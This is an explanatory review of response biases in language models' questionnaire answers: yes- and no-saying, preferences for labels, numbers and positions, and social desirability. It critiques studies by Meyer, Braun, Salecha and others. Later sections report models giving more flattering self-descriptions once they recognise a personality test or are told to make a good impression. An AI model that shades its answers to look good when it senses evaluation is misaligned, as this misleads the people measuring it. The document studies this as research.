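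An average lean of 0.30 points also occurs in people. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* reports an acquiescence index for Brazilian public school students that averaged 2.95 on a scale with a midpoint of 3, with a standard deviation of 0.37. If these scores also follow a bell curve, the students' average distance from the midpoint was also about 0.3 points. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ and young people vary more in acquiescence than adults do. Still, it suggests that models are unusual less for the size of their biases than for how little they differ from one another in other ways.

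Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) report further evidence for this in *Personality Without Persons?*. They chose the most suitable of five Big Five inventories and gave it to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores.

The bias share also does not describe any single model. If every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.5 and they differed only in bias, the share would be 100%, yet each model would have a clear and recoverable agreeableness score. Meyer and colleagues found, however, that the models' trait estimates cluster near 3 for all five traits, which is the value a respondent gets when the direction of an item makes no difference to the answer.

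### Do more capable models have less bias?

Among the 46 open-weight models, larger ones were slightly less biased. The correlations between the absolute size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −.14 to −.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about .29 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, though a strong one is unlikely. Even a correlation of −.25 means that size accounts for only about 6% of the variation in absolute bias.

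The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones, and the difference was significant on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their median absolute bias was the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, between one and two times as large on neuroticism, and roughly twice as large on openness and extraversion.

Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average person, whose bias is smaller, and conclude that even the proprietary models are more biased than people. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in individual people's answers, which does make a person's absolute bias look larger than it is. But averaging also cancels real yea-saying against real nay-saying, so most individual people would look biased next to the average person. The comparison with the median person is fairer, although it favors the models somewhat.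 By that comparison, the best models in the study are near the human range on some traits and outside it on others.

Across the ten proprietary models, the correlations between forward-keyed and reverse-coded averages were weaker than in the open-weight set but still outside the negative range typical of people. Ten models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and an observed value of +.3, for instance, would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.4 to +.8. Meyer and colleagues gave these models the personality inventory in April 2026, so the results do not cover models released since.

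Size and ownership are also crude stand-ins for capability. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten older and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. The study asked each model both whether it approved of an action and whether it opposed the action, then used the same kind of sums and differences to separate the model's view from its response bias. Every model showed some response bias, and neither release date nor model size predicted the pattern of bias.

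Reasoning might help, because a model that writes out its thoughts before answering may notice whether an item is reverse-coded. Meyer and colleagues ran the proprietary models on the personality inventory both with and without reasoning, but their main results do not compare the two. The direct evidence on personality ratings comes from *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025), which gave open-weight models the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a 27-item questionnaire on three darker traits, including narcissism.

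Tosato and colleagues measured how much a model's answer to the same item varied between runs. Turning on reasoning made no significant overall difference with the original items, but it increased the variation with items they had rewritten to suit language models. The models produced different justifications on different runs and so arrived at different answers. The reasoning experiments ran at a temperature of 0.6 and the others at zero, so extra randomness in word choice may account for part of the increase.

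Larger models also gave less variable answers, though even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.4 on a five-point scale. Variation between runs is different from directional bias, because a model that answers 4 to every item has no variation but is biased 1 point above the midpoint.

Huang measured directional bias with and without reasoning, and the results differed between models. Claude Opus 5 had several distinct biases with reasoning off, but all of them were small at maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6-Luna had a bias toward the affirmative verdict at every level of reasoning effort, between 0.16 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias. Huang concludes that reasoning changes the form of these biases without removing them. This is the closest available evidence on whether reasoning would reduce bias in personality ratings, but Huang tested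 yes-or-no verdicts on moral dilemmas, which is a different task.

### Where the assumptions could fail

For a single respondent, the measurement model turns two averages into two estimates, so no data are left to test its assumptions. It assumes, for example, that the bias is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* (2017) calls this improbable in people, partly because reverse-coded items often contain negations. The respondent with averages of 4.0 and 3.6 could have a trait of 3.2 and a constant bias of 0.8, or a trait of exactly 3 with a bias of 1.0 on forward-keyed items and 0.6 on reverse-coded ones. Small departures from the midpoint in one language model's trait estimate are therefore weak evidence about the trait.

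The measurement model also treats all items as equally good measures of the trait, though in practice some may reflect it more weakly than others. Suppose a respondent has a trait of 4 and no bias, but the reverse-coded items respond only half as strongly to the trait. The averages are then 4.0 and 2.5, and the method gives a bias estimate of 0.25 when the true bias is zero. This can distort estimates for individuals, but it cannot by itself make the correlation across respondents positive. If respondents differ only in the trait, the correlation will be negative as long as the reverse-coded items respond to the trait in the intended direction, even weakly.

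The formula for the bias share assumes that trait and bias are independent. That may not hold in people, since some researchers have found that yeasayers are more extraverted. The sign of the correlation doesn't depend on this assumption, because any link between trait and bias enters the covariance twice with opposite signs and cancels. The link makes one average vary more than the other, which pushes the correlation away from zero, but the effect is small. If the true bias share were 85% and trait and bias correlated at .5, the formula would give about 87%.

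Additivity is a more serious assumption, because acquiescence may replace a respondent's real answer instead of adding to it. Nieto, Garrido and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores*, illustrate this with two imaginary people answering ten items on a four-point scale, five of them reverse-coded. Honest answers would give them recoded totals of 14 and 36. If both replace every disagreement with agreement, the totals become 24 and 26. Under the estimators of Meyer and colleagues, each person then has a bias of 1 point, and the estimated difference between their traits shrinks from 2.2 points per item to 0.2.

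Something similar could be true of language models. Imagine one that gives a stock answer of 4 to three-quarters of the items and answers the rest according to a trait level of 4. It averages 4.0 on forward-keyed items and 3.5 on reverse-coded items, so its trait estimate is 3.25. The trait is real, but most of the answers do not depend on it. A high bias share therefore accurately describes the answers the model gave, but it is a less certain guide to how the model would answer without the stock responses.

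Nieto and colleagues also tested a more flexible version of this model, called random intercept item factor analysis, on simulated data. Like the simpler model, it gives each respondent a constant offset, but it lets items differ in how strongly they reflect the trait. Adding the offset made the model fit the data extremely well, but the estimates of respondents' true scores were no better than when the bias was ignored. A good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has separated the trait from the bias correctly.

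The limits of the scale can also make the estimates of both trait and bias too low. A respondent with a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 1 should average 5.5 on forward-keyed items, but the highest possible answer is 5. If the forward-keyed average is 5 and the reverse-coded average is 2.5 as expected, the estimates are 4.25 for the trait and 0.75 for the bias.

More generally, because both averages must lie between 1 and 5, the distance of the trait estimate from 3 plus the absolute size of the bias estimate cannot exceed 2. A model with a bias of 1.5 can only get a trait estimate between 2.5 and 3.5, and one with a bias of 2 must get exactly 3. The most biased models must therefore get moderate trait estimates. But a bias of 0.30, the average on the personality scales, still allows trait estimates from 1.3 to 4.7, so the limits of the scale do not explain why most models cluster near the middle.

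Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical model has no separate terms for a preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint. A preference for extremes exaggerates both the trait and bias estimates. A preference for the midpoint shrinks both, and can make a language model look moderate and unbiased.

At temperature zero, a model's answers involve no random sampling, so the noise term mostly reflects its particular reaction to each item, beyond its trait and bias. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured such reactions by having ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as pleasantness and concreteness. After accounting for what the models agreed on, each model's general lean, and random variation between repeated ratings, 16.9% of the variance on average came from how particular models rated particular words. These reactions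 were also coherent, since a model's deviations on one quality were easier to predict from its own deviations on the others than from those of other models. A questionnaire score averages such differences away, so two models with the same trait and bias estimates may still answer many items differently.

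## Telling agreement apart from a preference for a word, a number or a position

The bias estimate in the measurement model shows how far a language model leans towards one end of the scale, but not which feature of the answer attracts it. On most rating scales, "strongly agree" is also the highest number and the last option in the list. A model that answers 5 to every item may be agreeing with the statements, choosing high numbers or picking the last option. On yes-or-no questions, it may also favor one of the two words.

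### One item and five habits

Suppose a model has no disposition either way on the statement "I worry about things", so that habit alone decides its answer. A model that habitually agrees with statements answers "yes" to "Do you agree that you worry about things?" and "no" to "Do you disagree that you worry about things?", because both answers endorse the statement. A model that favors a particular word, whether "yes" or "no", gives that word both times.

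A rating scale removes both words, and the researcher can then vary the numbers and the order separately. To detect a preference for high numbers, the researcher can renumber the scale so that 1 means "strongly agree", leaving the words in place. A model that agrees with the statement switches from 5 to 1, while a model that prefers high numbers stays at 5 and now appears to disagree. To detect a preference for the last place, the researcher can print the original list upside down, with "5: strongly agree" at the top.

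The table shows the answer that each habit produces if the yes-or-no questions offer "yes" first. A dash means that the habit predicts nothing.

| Habit | "Do you agree that you worry?" | "Do you disagree that you worry?" | "Strongly agree" is 5 and last | "Strongly agree" is 1 and last | "Strongly agree" is 5 and first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the statement | Yes | No | 5 | 1 | 5 |
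| Answering "yes" | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Answering "no" | No | No | – | – | – |
| Choosing high numbers | – | – | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Choosing the last option | No | No | 5 | 1 | 1 |

When "no" is always the last option, researchers can't distinguish a preference for "no" from a preference for the last option. Offering "no" first in some trials separates them. A model that chooses "A: agree" over "B: disagree" may also favor the letter A or the first position. Keeping "agree" first but labeling it B separates the preference for the letter from the preference for the position.

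Researchers often reverse a scale by keeping the numbers 1 to 5 in place and moving the words, which changes the number and the position of "strongly agree" together. If the model still answers 5, it isn't simply agreeing, but it could be following either the number or the position.

Answering "yes" to both "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" doesn't prove that a respondent prefers the word "yes". Some people acquiesce out of deference, and they may answer "yes" to the second question because they take it as a hint that disagreement is expected.

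Adding a reverse-coded item, such as "I keep my cool", shows that a model has some response habit but not which one. On the usual scale, where 5 means agreement and is the last option, a model that agrees with everything, one that prefers high numbers and one that picks the last option all answer 5 to both the original item and the reversed one.

### Reversing the scale on every item, or on half of them

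Suppose a questionnaire has ten neuroticism items, all forward-keyed. A model has a trait level of 3.4 and a preference for high numbers that adds 0.6 to every answer, so it averages 4.0 on the usual 1–5 scale, where 5 means "strongly agree". If the scale is reversed so that 1 means "strongly agree", the model's unbiased answer would be 6 − 3.4 = 2.6, and its preference raises this to 3.2. That converts back to a score of 6 − 3.2 = 2.8. Reversing the scale therefore changes the error from 0.6 too high to 0.6 too low.

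In the notation of the measurement model, the average agreement is $\theta + b$ on the usual scale and $\theta - b$ on the reversed one. Either version alone gives one equation with two unknowns, so a researcher who sees only the 2.8 can't tell whether the model has a low trait or a bias. Reversing the scale on five of the ten items gives both equations. Averaging 4.0 and 2.8 recovers the trait, $\theta = 3.4$, and half their difference recovers the bias, $b = 0.6$. Meyer and colleagues propose this half-reversal after finding that reversing the whole scale did not remove the effect of bias, but they have not tested it. Giving the full questionnaire both ways would supply the same equations but require twice as many answers.

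Half-reversal separates the trait only from a preference for certain numbers or positions. If the extra 0.6 comes from a tendency to agree, it moves with the words, so both halves average 4.0 and the bias stays hidden. Detecting it requires reverse-coded items.

A model might also assume that 5 means strong agreement, as it does in most questionnaires, even when the instructions define the scale the other way. It would then give an item the same number under both versions of the scale, and translating the answers from the reversed version back would push its score towards 3 whatever its trait. Unlike a model that prefers high numbers, it would still vary its answers with the content of the items.

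### Braun's test of "do you disagree"

According to Braun, the first study to look specifically for acquiescence in language models was *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja and colleagues, 2024). It tested nine models from the generation of Llama 2 and GPT-3 on 2,578 pairs of questions covering several biases known from human surveys. The models were sensitive to changes in wording, but generally not in the ways that people are.

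Braun (2025) points out in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that only 176 of those questions concerned acquiescence, and objects to how Tjuatja and colleagues reworded them. For example, they turned a choice between being a sharer and a receiver of news into a question beginning "wouldn't you say you are more of a sharer". It is often unclear whether "yes" to such a question means agreement, and the negative wording influences people's answers.

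Braun used 7,595 questions from nine tasks, seven in English and one each in German and Polish. Most ask a model to classify a legal text, for instance whether a contract clause limits a party's liability. Braun worded each question in five ways, making 37,975 variations. The neutral version offered two named options, such as "Cap" or "Uncapped". The other four asked for a yes or no, using a plain question, "do you agree", "don't you agree" or "do you disagree". The five models tested were two Llama models, Mistral Small, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o.

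In English, all five models answered "no" to the plain question 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second neutral option. "Do you agree" had a similar effect. With "do you disagree", where "no" means agreement, four of the five models again answered "no" more often, but Llama-3.3-70B did so 83% less often. Braun concludes that the models favor the word "no", whether it indicates agreement or disagreement.

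Braun's counts do not support that conclusion well. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares "no" with the second neutral option, but "no" there corresponds to the first. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option 2,915 times, so to be consistent it should have answered "no" to "do you disagree" 2,915 times, but it did so only 1,390 times. By this comparison, all five models answered "no" less often than their neutral choices implied.

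A simpler check uses only the "do you agree" and "do you disagree" versions, without the neutral one. The two versions call for opposite answers, so a consistent model answers "yes" to exactly half of the questions in the two sets combined. The percentages below follow from Braun's English counts.

| Model | First option, neutral version | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | "Yes" overall |
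|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the five models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o has almost no lean. Even this lean may not be a preference for the word. Braun's prompts offered "Yes" before "No", so a model could have favored the first option, or it could have misread the double negative.

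The neutral version also seems to have been biased. About half of the clauses in the liability task contain a cap, but Llama-3.1-8B answered "Cap" for 1,241 of 1,246. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, it answered "no" 790 times, and 581 of those answers were correct, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 80%. Much of the apparent rise in "no" on this task therefore came from correct answers replacing wrong ones.

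Braun's criticism of the "don't you agree" wording is better supported. In English, changing "do" to "don't" raised the share of "yes" answers by 4 to 8 percentage points in all five models.

Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, moving from the neutral version to "do you agree" raised the number of "no" answers by 268% for Mistral but lowered it by 57% for Gemma. In Polish, the same change raised it by 425% for Gemma and lowered it by 51% for Llama-3.1-8B. These results may have little to do with language, because German and Polish had only one task each, both about unfair or invalid contract terms, and neither task appeared in English.

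Legal classification also differs from self-report. In the liability task, a clause either limits liability or it doesn't, so we can tell a bias from a correct answer. "I worry about things" has no answer key for a language model, and a model's habits may influence its answer more when the text doesn't settle it. Braun also tried only one prompt for each wording. None of the questions used a rating scale, so the results can't show whether these models prefer high numbers.

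### Models that favor "yes" and models that favor "no"

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) reports a larger test, which gave 29 models short inferences about words such as "probably" and "might". In one item, the models are told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. The benchmark's 14,320 prompts include both valid and invalid inferences. Each inference also appears in a negated form, such as "Is it false that...?", which reverses the correct answer.

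The bias score is accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" minus accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The scores ran from +0.84 for Qwen3-0.6B to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4 model. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The personality data were similarly spread on both sides of zero.

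Models from the same family can lean in opposite directions. Qwen 3 scored +0.53 at 1.7 billion parameters, −0.57 at 4 billion and +0.28 at 8 billion. Among the newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini scored −0.34. Hasan and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could, so these scores are for immediate answers.

The score measures a preference for a word and does not detect agreement with statements. A model that accepted every conclusion, valid or not, would answer "yes" to "Is it true that...?" and "no" to "Is it false that...?". It would be right on half of the questions of each kind and score 0.

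Gemma 3 12B comes close to this. Its bias score is −0.02, but it accepted 55% of the invalid conclusions when the question was affirmative and gave the answer that upholds them 78% of the time when the question was negated. Acquiescence in the strict sense would produce this pattern, but some of the invalid inferences are fallacies that look valid, and the model may simply have mistaken them for valid ones.

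The benchmark also supports Braun's doubts about negative questions. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with versions using "not correct" and "not valid". The logic is identical, but average accuracy fell from 52% to 34% with the "not" versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 79% to 18%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 24% to 85%. Accuracy so far below chance suggests that the model treated "Is it not correct that...?" as a request to confirm the statement, as English speakers often do. It would therefore be a mistake to count its "yes" answers as a yes-bias, and even scoring them as logical errors is harsh.

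*RBCorr* (2026), by contrast, reports a moderate lean towards "no" in every model it tested on yes-or-no data sets. It used different questions from Hasan and colleagues, and its prompts included worked examples, while theirs did not. Word preferences seem to depend partly on the task. In Hasan and colleagues' data, 28 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" on the easiest inference, from "probably" to "might", while the models split roughly in half on the two hardest.

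In moral dilemmas, too, a preference for a word can look like a disposition. A model that answers "no" to "Should you pull the lever?" may favor inaction or the word "no". Asking "Should you leave the lever alone?" separates the two, since a model that favors inaction now has to answer "yes". *OMIT the Action* (2026) aims to make this separation and calls the preference for inaction that persists across rewordings "framing-invariant omission bias". Huang's questions about approving and opposing the same action use the same logic.

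### Letters, numbers and places in survey answers

The order and labels of the options can also govern a model's answers to survey questions. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found this in 43 models given questions from the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. The models leaned towards options labeled "A", for example. When the researchers randomized the order to cancel out this bias, models of all sizes tended to choose every option equally often. The bias had hidden the lack of any consistent answer, much as the trait estimates of Meyer and colleagues gather near the midpoint once the bias is removed.

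In a later study, *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in LLM Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 questions from the World Values Survey to nine models, 25 times for each version of a question. All nine leaned towards the other end of the list, choosing an answer more often when it came last. Rupprecht and colleagues call this a recency bias, but their reversal turned "1: very important" into "5: very important", so the option that moved to the end also received the highest number. A preference for high numbers would have produced the same result.

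The effect can be large. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested a small model, Phi-3-mini, and flipped the response scale in a random half of the samples. Average answers differed between the two orders by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. A preference for one end of the scale raises the average in one order and lowers it in the other, so the preference shifts each average by half of this gap, or 0.4 points. That is about a third more than the average bias Meyer and colleagues measured in personality ratings, though the model's small size may explain some of it.

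Whether an option's label or its position matters more probably varies between models. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that models respond mainly to the label. It treats the size of the bias as well established but notes that researchers still disagree about its direction.

An average can also hide how a model arrived at its lean. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, split a common measure of option bias into two parts. They ask each multiple-choice question several times, rotating the options so that each one appears once under every letter. A model that sticks to the same content then lands on every letter equally often, so only questions on which its choice changes can make the totals uneven. This gives

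$$\text{option bias} = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

Option bias here is the standard deviation, across letters, of each letter's share of the answers. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen content changes, and positional skew is the same standard deviation calculated only on those questions.

Suppose two models answer questions with two options. The first changes its choice on 40% of questions and picks A in 60% of its answers to them, so its skew is 0.1 and its option bias is 0.04. The second changes its choice on only 10% of questions but picks A in 90% of its answers to them, so its skew is 0.4 and its option bias is also 0.04. The first model's answers are far less dependable, but both models get the same overall score.

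Across 41 models and 12 tests with correct answers, Ok and colleagues found that reordering the options changed a model's choice mostly on questions where its two leading options had nearly equal probability. The rate of changed choices fell steeply as accuracy rose. If the same holds for self-report, order should matter most on items where a model has no clear answer, and there may be many of these.

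For most published personality scores, nobody has run enough of these variations to tell which habit the model has. In Meyer and colleagues' main condition, a lean towards the high end could be agreement, a preference for large numbers or a preference for the last option. They also found directional bias in lottery tasks, where the model chooses between two gambles and has no statement to agree with. "Acquiescence" is often too narrow a name for what these studies measure. "Response bias" is safer unless the model keeps endorsing statements when the words, numbers and positions change.

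## Social desirability and its difference from agreement bias

Changing the words, numbers and positions of the options can reveal a response habit that doesn't depend on an item's content, but not social desirability bias, which does. For example, a respondent who wants approval agrees with the agreeableness item "I am kind to others" (forward-keyed) and disagrees with "I am often rude" (reverse-coded), whereas one who acquiesces agrees with both.

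| Respondent | "I am kind to others" | "I am often rude" | "I am often rude", recoded | Agreeableness score | Agree bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and honest | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Unkind but seeking approval | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Agrees with everything | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The first two respondents give identical answers, so the reverse-coded item doesn't distinguish them. The measurement model of Meyer and colleagues, which splits answers into a trait and a constant lean, would attribute all of the flattery to the trait.

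The two biases can still share a motive. People who acquiesce out of deference also want approval, but they seek it by agreeing with the questioner rather than by claiming good qualities.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces research on social desirability from Allen Edwards, who in the 1950s described people's tendency to endorse desirable statements about themselves and reject undesirable ones, to the scale that Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published in 1960. To catch flattering answers, the scale includes admirable but very rare behavior, such as always being courteous to disagreeable people. Someone who claims many such virtues is probably exaggerating. This reasoning is weaker for a language model, because an assistant trained to be polite may really be courteous to nearly everyone.

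The same problem affects ordinary personality scores. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on a five-point scale, against human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. It also scored higher than people on openness and agreeableness, but its extraversion was 3.10, slightly below the human average of 3.18. Apart from extraversion, this is the profile that self-flattering answers would produce. It could also be a fair description of a careful, even-tempered assistant, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

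### When both opposites are attractive

Seeking approval can also produce double agreement. "I speak my mind" and "I choose my words with care" point in opposite directions on a scale of frankness, but both are flattering. A respondent who wants approval may answer 5 to both and get an agree bias index of 4, the same as someone who agrees with everything. The same respondent would reject two unattractive opposites, such as "I am tactless" and "I am evasive", which looks like nay-saying.

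Using all four statements separates the habits.

| Respondent | "I speak my mind" | "I am tactless" | "I choose my words with care" | "I am evasive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Agrees | Agrees | Disagrees | Disagrees |
| Evasive | Disagrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Seeks approval | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees | Disagrees |
| Agrees with everything | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |

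The psychologist Dean Peabody introduced this kind of design in 1967. *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives* (Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody, 2001) illustrates it with the words "cautious", "bold", "timid" and "rash". "Cautious" and "timid" describe similar behavior, but only "cautious" is complimentary.

Borkenau and Ostendorf (1989), in *Descriptive consistency and social desirability in self- and peer reports*, used 20 such sets with 300 German adults. One set contained the German words for outspoken, diplomatic, tactless and dishonest. For a set such as firm, severe, lenient and lax, participants judged whether they were more firm than lax and whether they were more lenient than severe. In the yes-or-no version, participants claimed both attractive opposites, such as firm and lenient, in 59% of the answer pairs. Their answers were consistent in content in 37% of pairs,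 and they claimed both unattractive opposites in under 4%. On rating scales, the first figure rose to 66%.

Acquiescence can't explain this preference, because Borkenau and Ostendorf put the desirable answer at the positive end of half the scales and at the negative end of the other half. Some of the answers may have been accurate, though. "Severe" and "lax" are more extreme than "firm" and "lenient", so a person in the middle can truthfully claim to be more firm than lax and more lenient than severe. But someone who is *extremely* more firm than lax can't truthfully claim to be more lenient than severe as well. When participants gave one scale the most flattering rating, about three-quarters of their answers to the other scale were flattering too.

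On a questionnaire full of such items, agreeing with both an item and its opposite would therefore be poor evidence of acquiescence, but the Big Five questionnaires contain few of them. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had two language models rate the desirability of Big Five statements from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. In their final 60-statement questionnaire, every statement that indicates agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, openness or low neuroticism scored above 5, and every statement that indicates the opposite scored below 5. On these items, socially desirable responding raises or lowers the trait score but has little effect on the estimate of agreement bias.

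Meyer and colleagues use this point to argue that social desirability doesn't explain the response bias in their data, and for personality items the argument is sound. They add that desirability would appear as differences in trait estimates, but that happens only if it affects some models' answers more than others. An equal effect would shift all the estimates together. The estimates in their main condition stayed near the midpoint, which is better evidence against a large shared effect there.

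### More questions, more flattering answers

An experiment can reveal more than a single set of scores by changing only the reason to look good. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tried this with a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and models that are now several generations old. They varied the number of questions in each prompt from 1 to 20 and started a new session for each batch. A prompt with 20 questions gives a model much more evidence that it is taking a personality test than a prompt with one.

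GPT-4's average scores moved toward the desirable end of every trait.

| Trait | One question at a time | Twenty at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations. A person that far above the mean scores higher than about 88% of people. For the other models, Salecha and colleagues compared one question with ten. The shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.48 for GPT-3.5, and 0.18 for Llama 2.

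They also tested whether the models could tell what the questions were for. Shown five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey, while showing it only one question, shifted its answers about as much as showing it five questions. This is the most useful result in the study, because the shift occurred without a longer prompt.

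Three controls made little difference. Salecha and colleagues shuffled all the items, shuffled them within each trait, or kept the original order. They also rewrote the items by hand, in case the models had memorized answers to the published wording, and tried temperatures from 0 to 1.2. The paraphrases make memorized sentences an unlikely explanation, but a model could still recognize a personality test by its subject matter.

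It is less clear which set of answers is distorted. GPT-4's scores for single questions were all within 0.64 points of the midpoint, so they may reflect a lack of context more than an honest self-description. This problem is easier to see in a similar experiment from O'Malley (2026), *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, in which four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1, answered four health questionnaires as a random member of the public. Showing all the items together moved scores significantly toward the desirable end in 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire.

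GPT-4o mini's anxiety score, for example, fell from 15.8 to 7.7 out of 21. The average in a large German sample is about 3, so the more flattering answers were also more realistic. Its score on a lifestyle questionnaire, where higher is healthier, rose from 61.6 to 75.2, close to a published human average of 73.9. O'Malley doesn't formally compare the scores with these averages, because the prompt left the imaginary person's age and sex open. The results also don't separate the effect of recognizing a test from other effects of a longer prompt, such as a more clinical tone or the mixture of topics.

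### How much of the shift was acquiescence

Salecha and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a version with every item reverse-coded and another with every item positively coded. The average shift was 0.81 points with the standard mixture, about 0.38 with only reverse-coded items, and 0.76 with only positively coded ones. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the study, Salecha says reverse coding was the only remedy that worked, though not very well.

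It is tempting to conclude that acquiescence caused about half of the shift. Suppose a growing wish to look good contributes $d$ points, and a growing tendency to agree adds $a$ points on average to the positively coded version and takes the same amount off the reverse-coded one. Then

$$d + a = 0.76, \qquad d - a = 0.38$$

which gives $d = 0.57$ and $a = 0.19$. By this estimate, acquiescence accounts for a quarter of the shift in the positively coded version. But the standard questionnaire mixes both kinds of item, so its shift should lie between 0.38 and 0.76, and it was 0.81. The additive account therefore doesn't fit well enough to yield a trustworthy share.

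Difficulty with negation could explain the reduction without any acquiescence. The reverse-coded version put negations in the questions. If GPT-4 misread some of them, a bias toward flattering answers would have shifted its scores on those items the wrong way. Misreading a fraction $p$ of the items would multiply the overall shift by $1 - 2p$, so misreading about 27% would reduce it from 0.81 to 0.38. The new items may also have been weaker opposites of the old ones.

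Acquiescence alone is a poor explanation of the results. With the standard items, GPT-4's scores rose on four traits and fell on neuroticism, and a flattering shift remained even when agreeing with an item usually meant claiming less of a desirable trait. The experiment does not show how much GPT-4 acquiesced overall. If a model adds half a point to every answer, whether it sees one question or 20, subtracting one condition's score from the other removes that bias.

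### Telling models to make a good impression

Okada and colleagues changed the incentive directly by giving each model the same questionnaire twice, once telling it to answer as honestly as possible and once telling it to make a really good impression. Psychologists use the same pair of instructions, known as "honest" and "fake-good", to study faking in people.

Okada and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and two smaller models from each of the three developers. The models answered as 50 invented people, whose descriptions specified a level of each Big Five trait with phrases such as "extremely" or "a bit". Because the researchers had chosen these levels, they could check whether a questionnaire recovered them.

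For each persona and trait, they subtracted the estimated honest score from the estimated fake-good score. They then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences across the 50 personas:

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean shift}}{\text{standard deviation of the shifts}}$$

The sign is reversed for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a more flattering score. The effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation, so a small, consistent shift can produce the same value as a larger, more variable one. For example, an average shift of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.4 gives an effect of 1.5, as does a shift of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.04. These effect sizes aren't comparable with those from Salecha and colleagues, who divided by the standard deviation of people's scores.

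Each model answered in two formats. In the first, it rated 60 statements separately on a seven-point scale. In the second, a graded forced-choice format, it saw the same statements in 30 pairs and chose a point between "left describes me much more accurately" and "right describes me much more accurately". The two statements in a pair measured different traits but were almost equally desirable. Their ratings on the nine-point desirability scale differed by 0.03 on average and by 0.18 at most. For example, one pair was "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure", both rated 9.00, and another was "Cut others to pieces" (1.00) and "Dislike myself" (1.02).

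GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the desirability ratings, which is a little circular because both also took the test. Still, on a sample of 100 adjectives, each model's ratings correlated at .95 with ratings from people.

The scoring method treats each statement as having a certain appeal $\mu$ to the respondent, which depends on the trait it measures. The answer to a pair depends on the difference in appeal, $\mu_R - \mu_L$, where the letters stand for right and left. Now suppose a habit of agreeing adds a constant $c$ to every statement's appeal, and a wish for approval adds $\lambda s$, where $s$ is the statement's desirability. The difference becomes

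$$(\mu_R + \lambda s_R + c) - (\mu_L + \lambda s_L + c) = \mu_R - \mu_L + \lambda(s_R - s_L)$$

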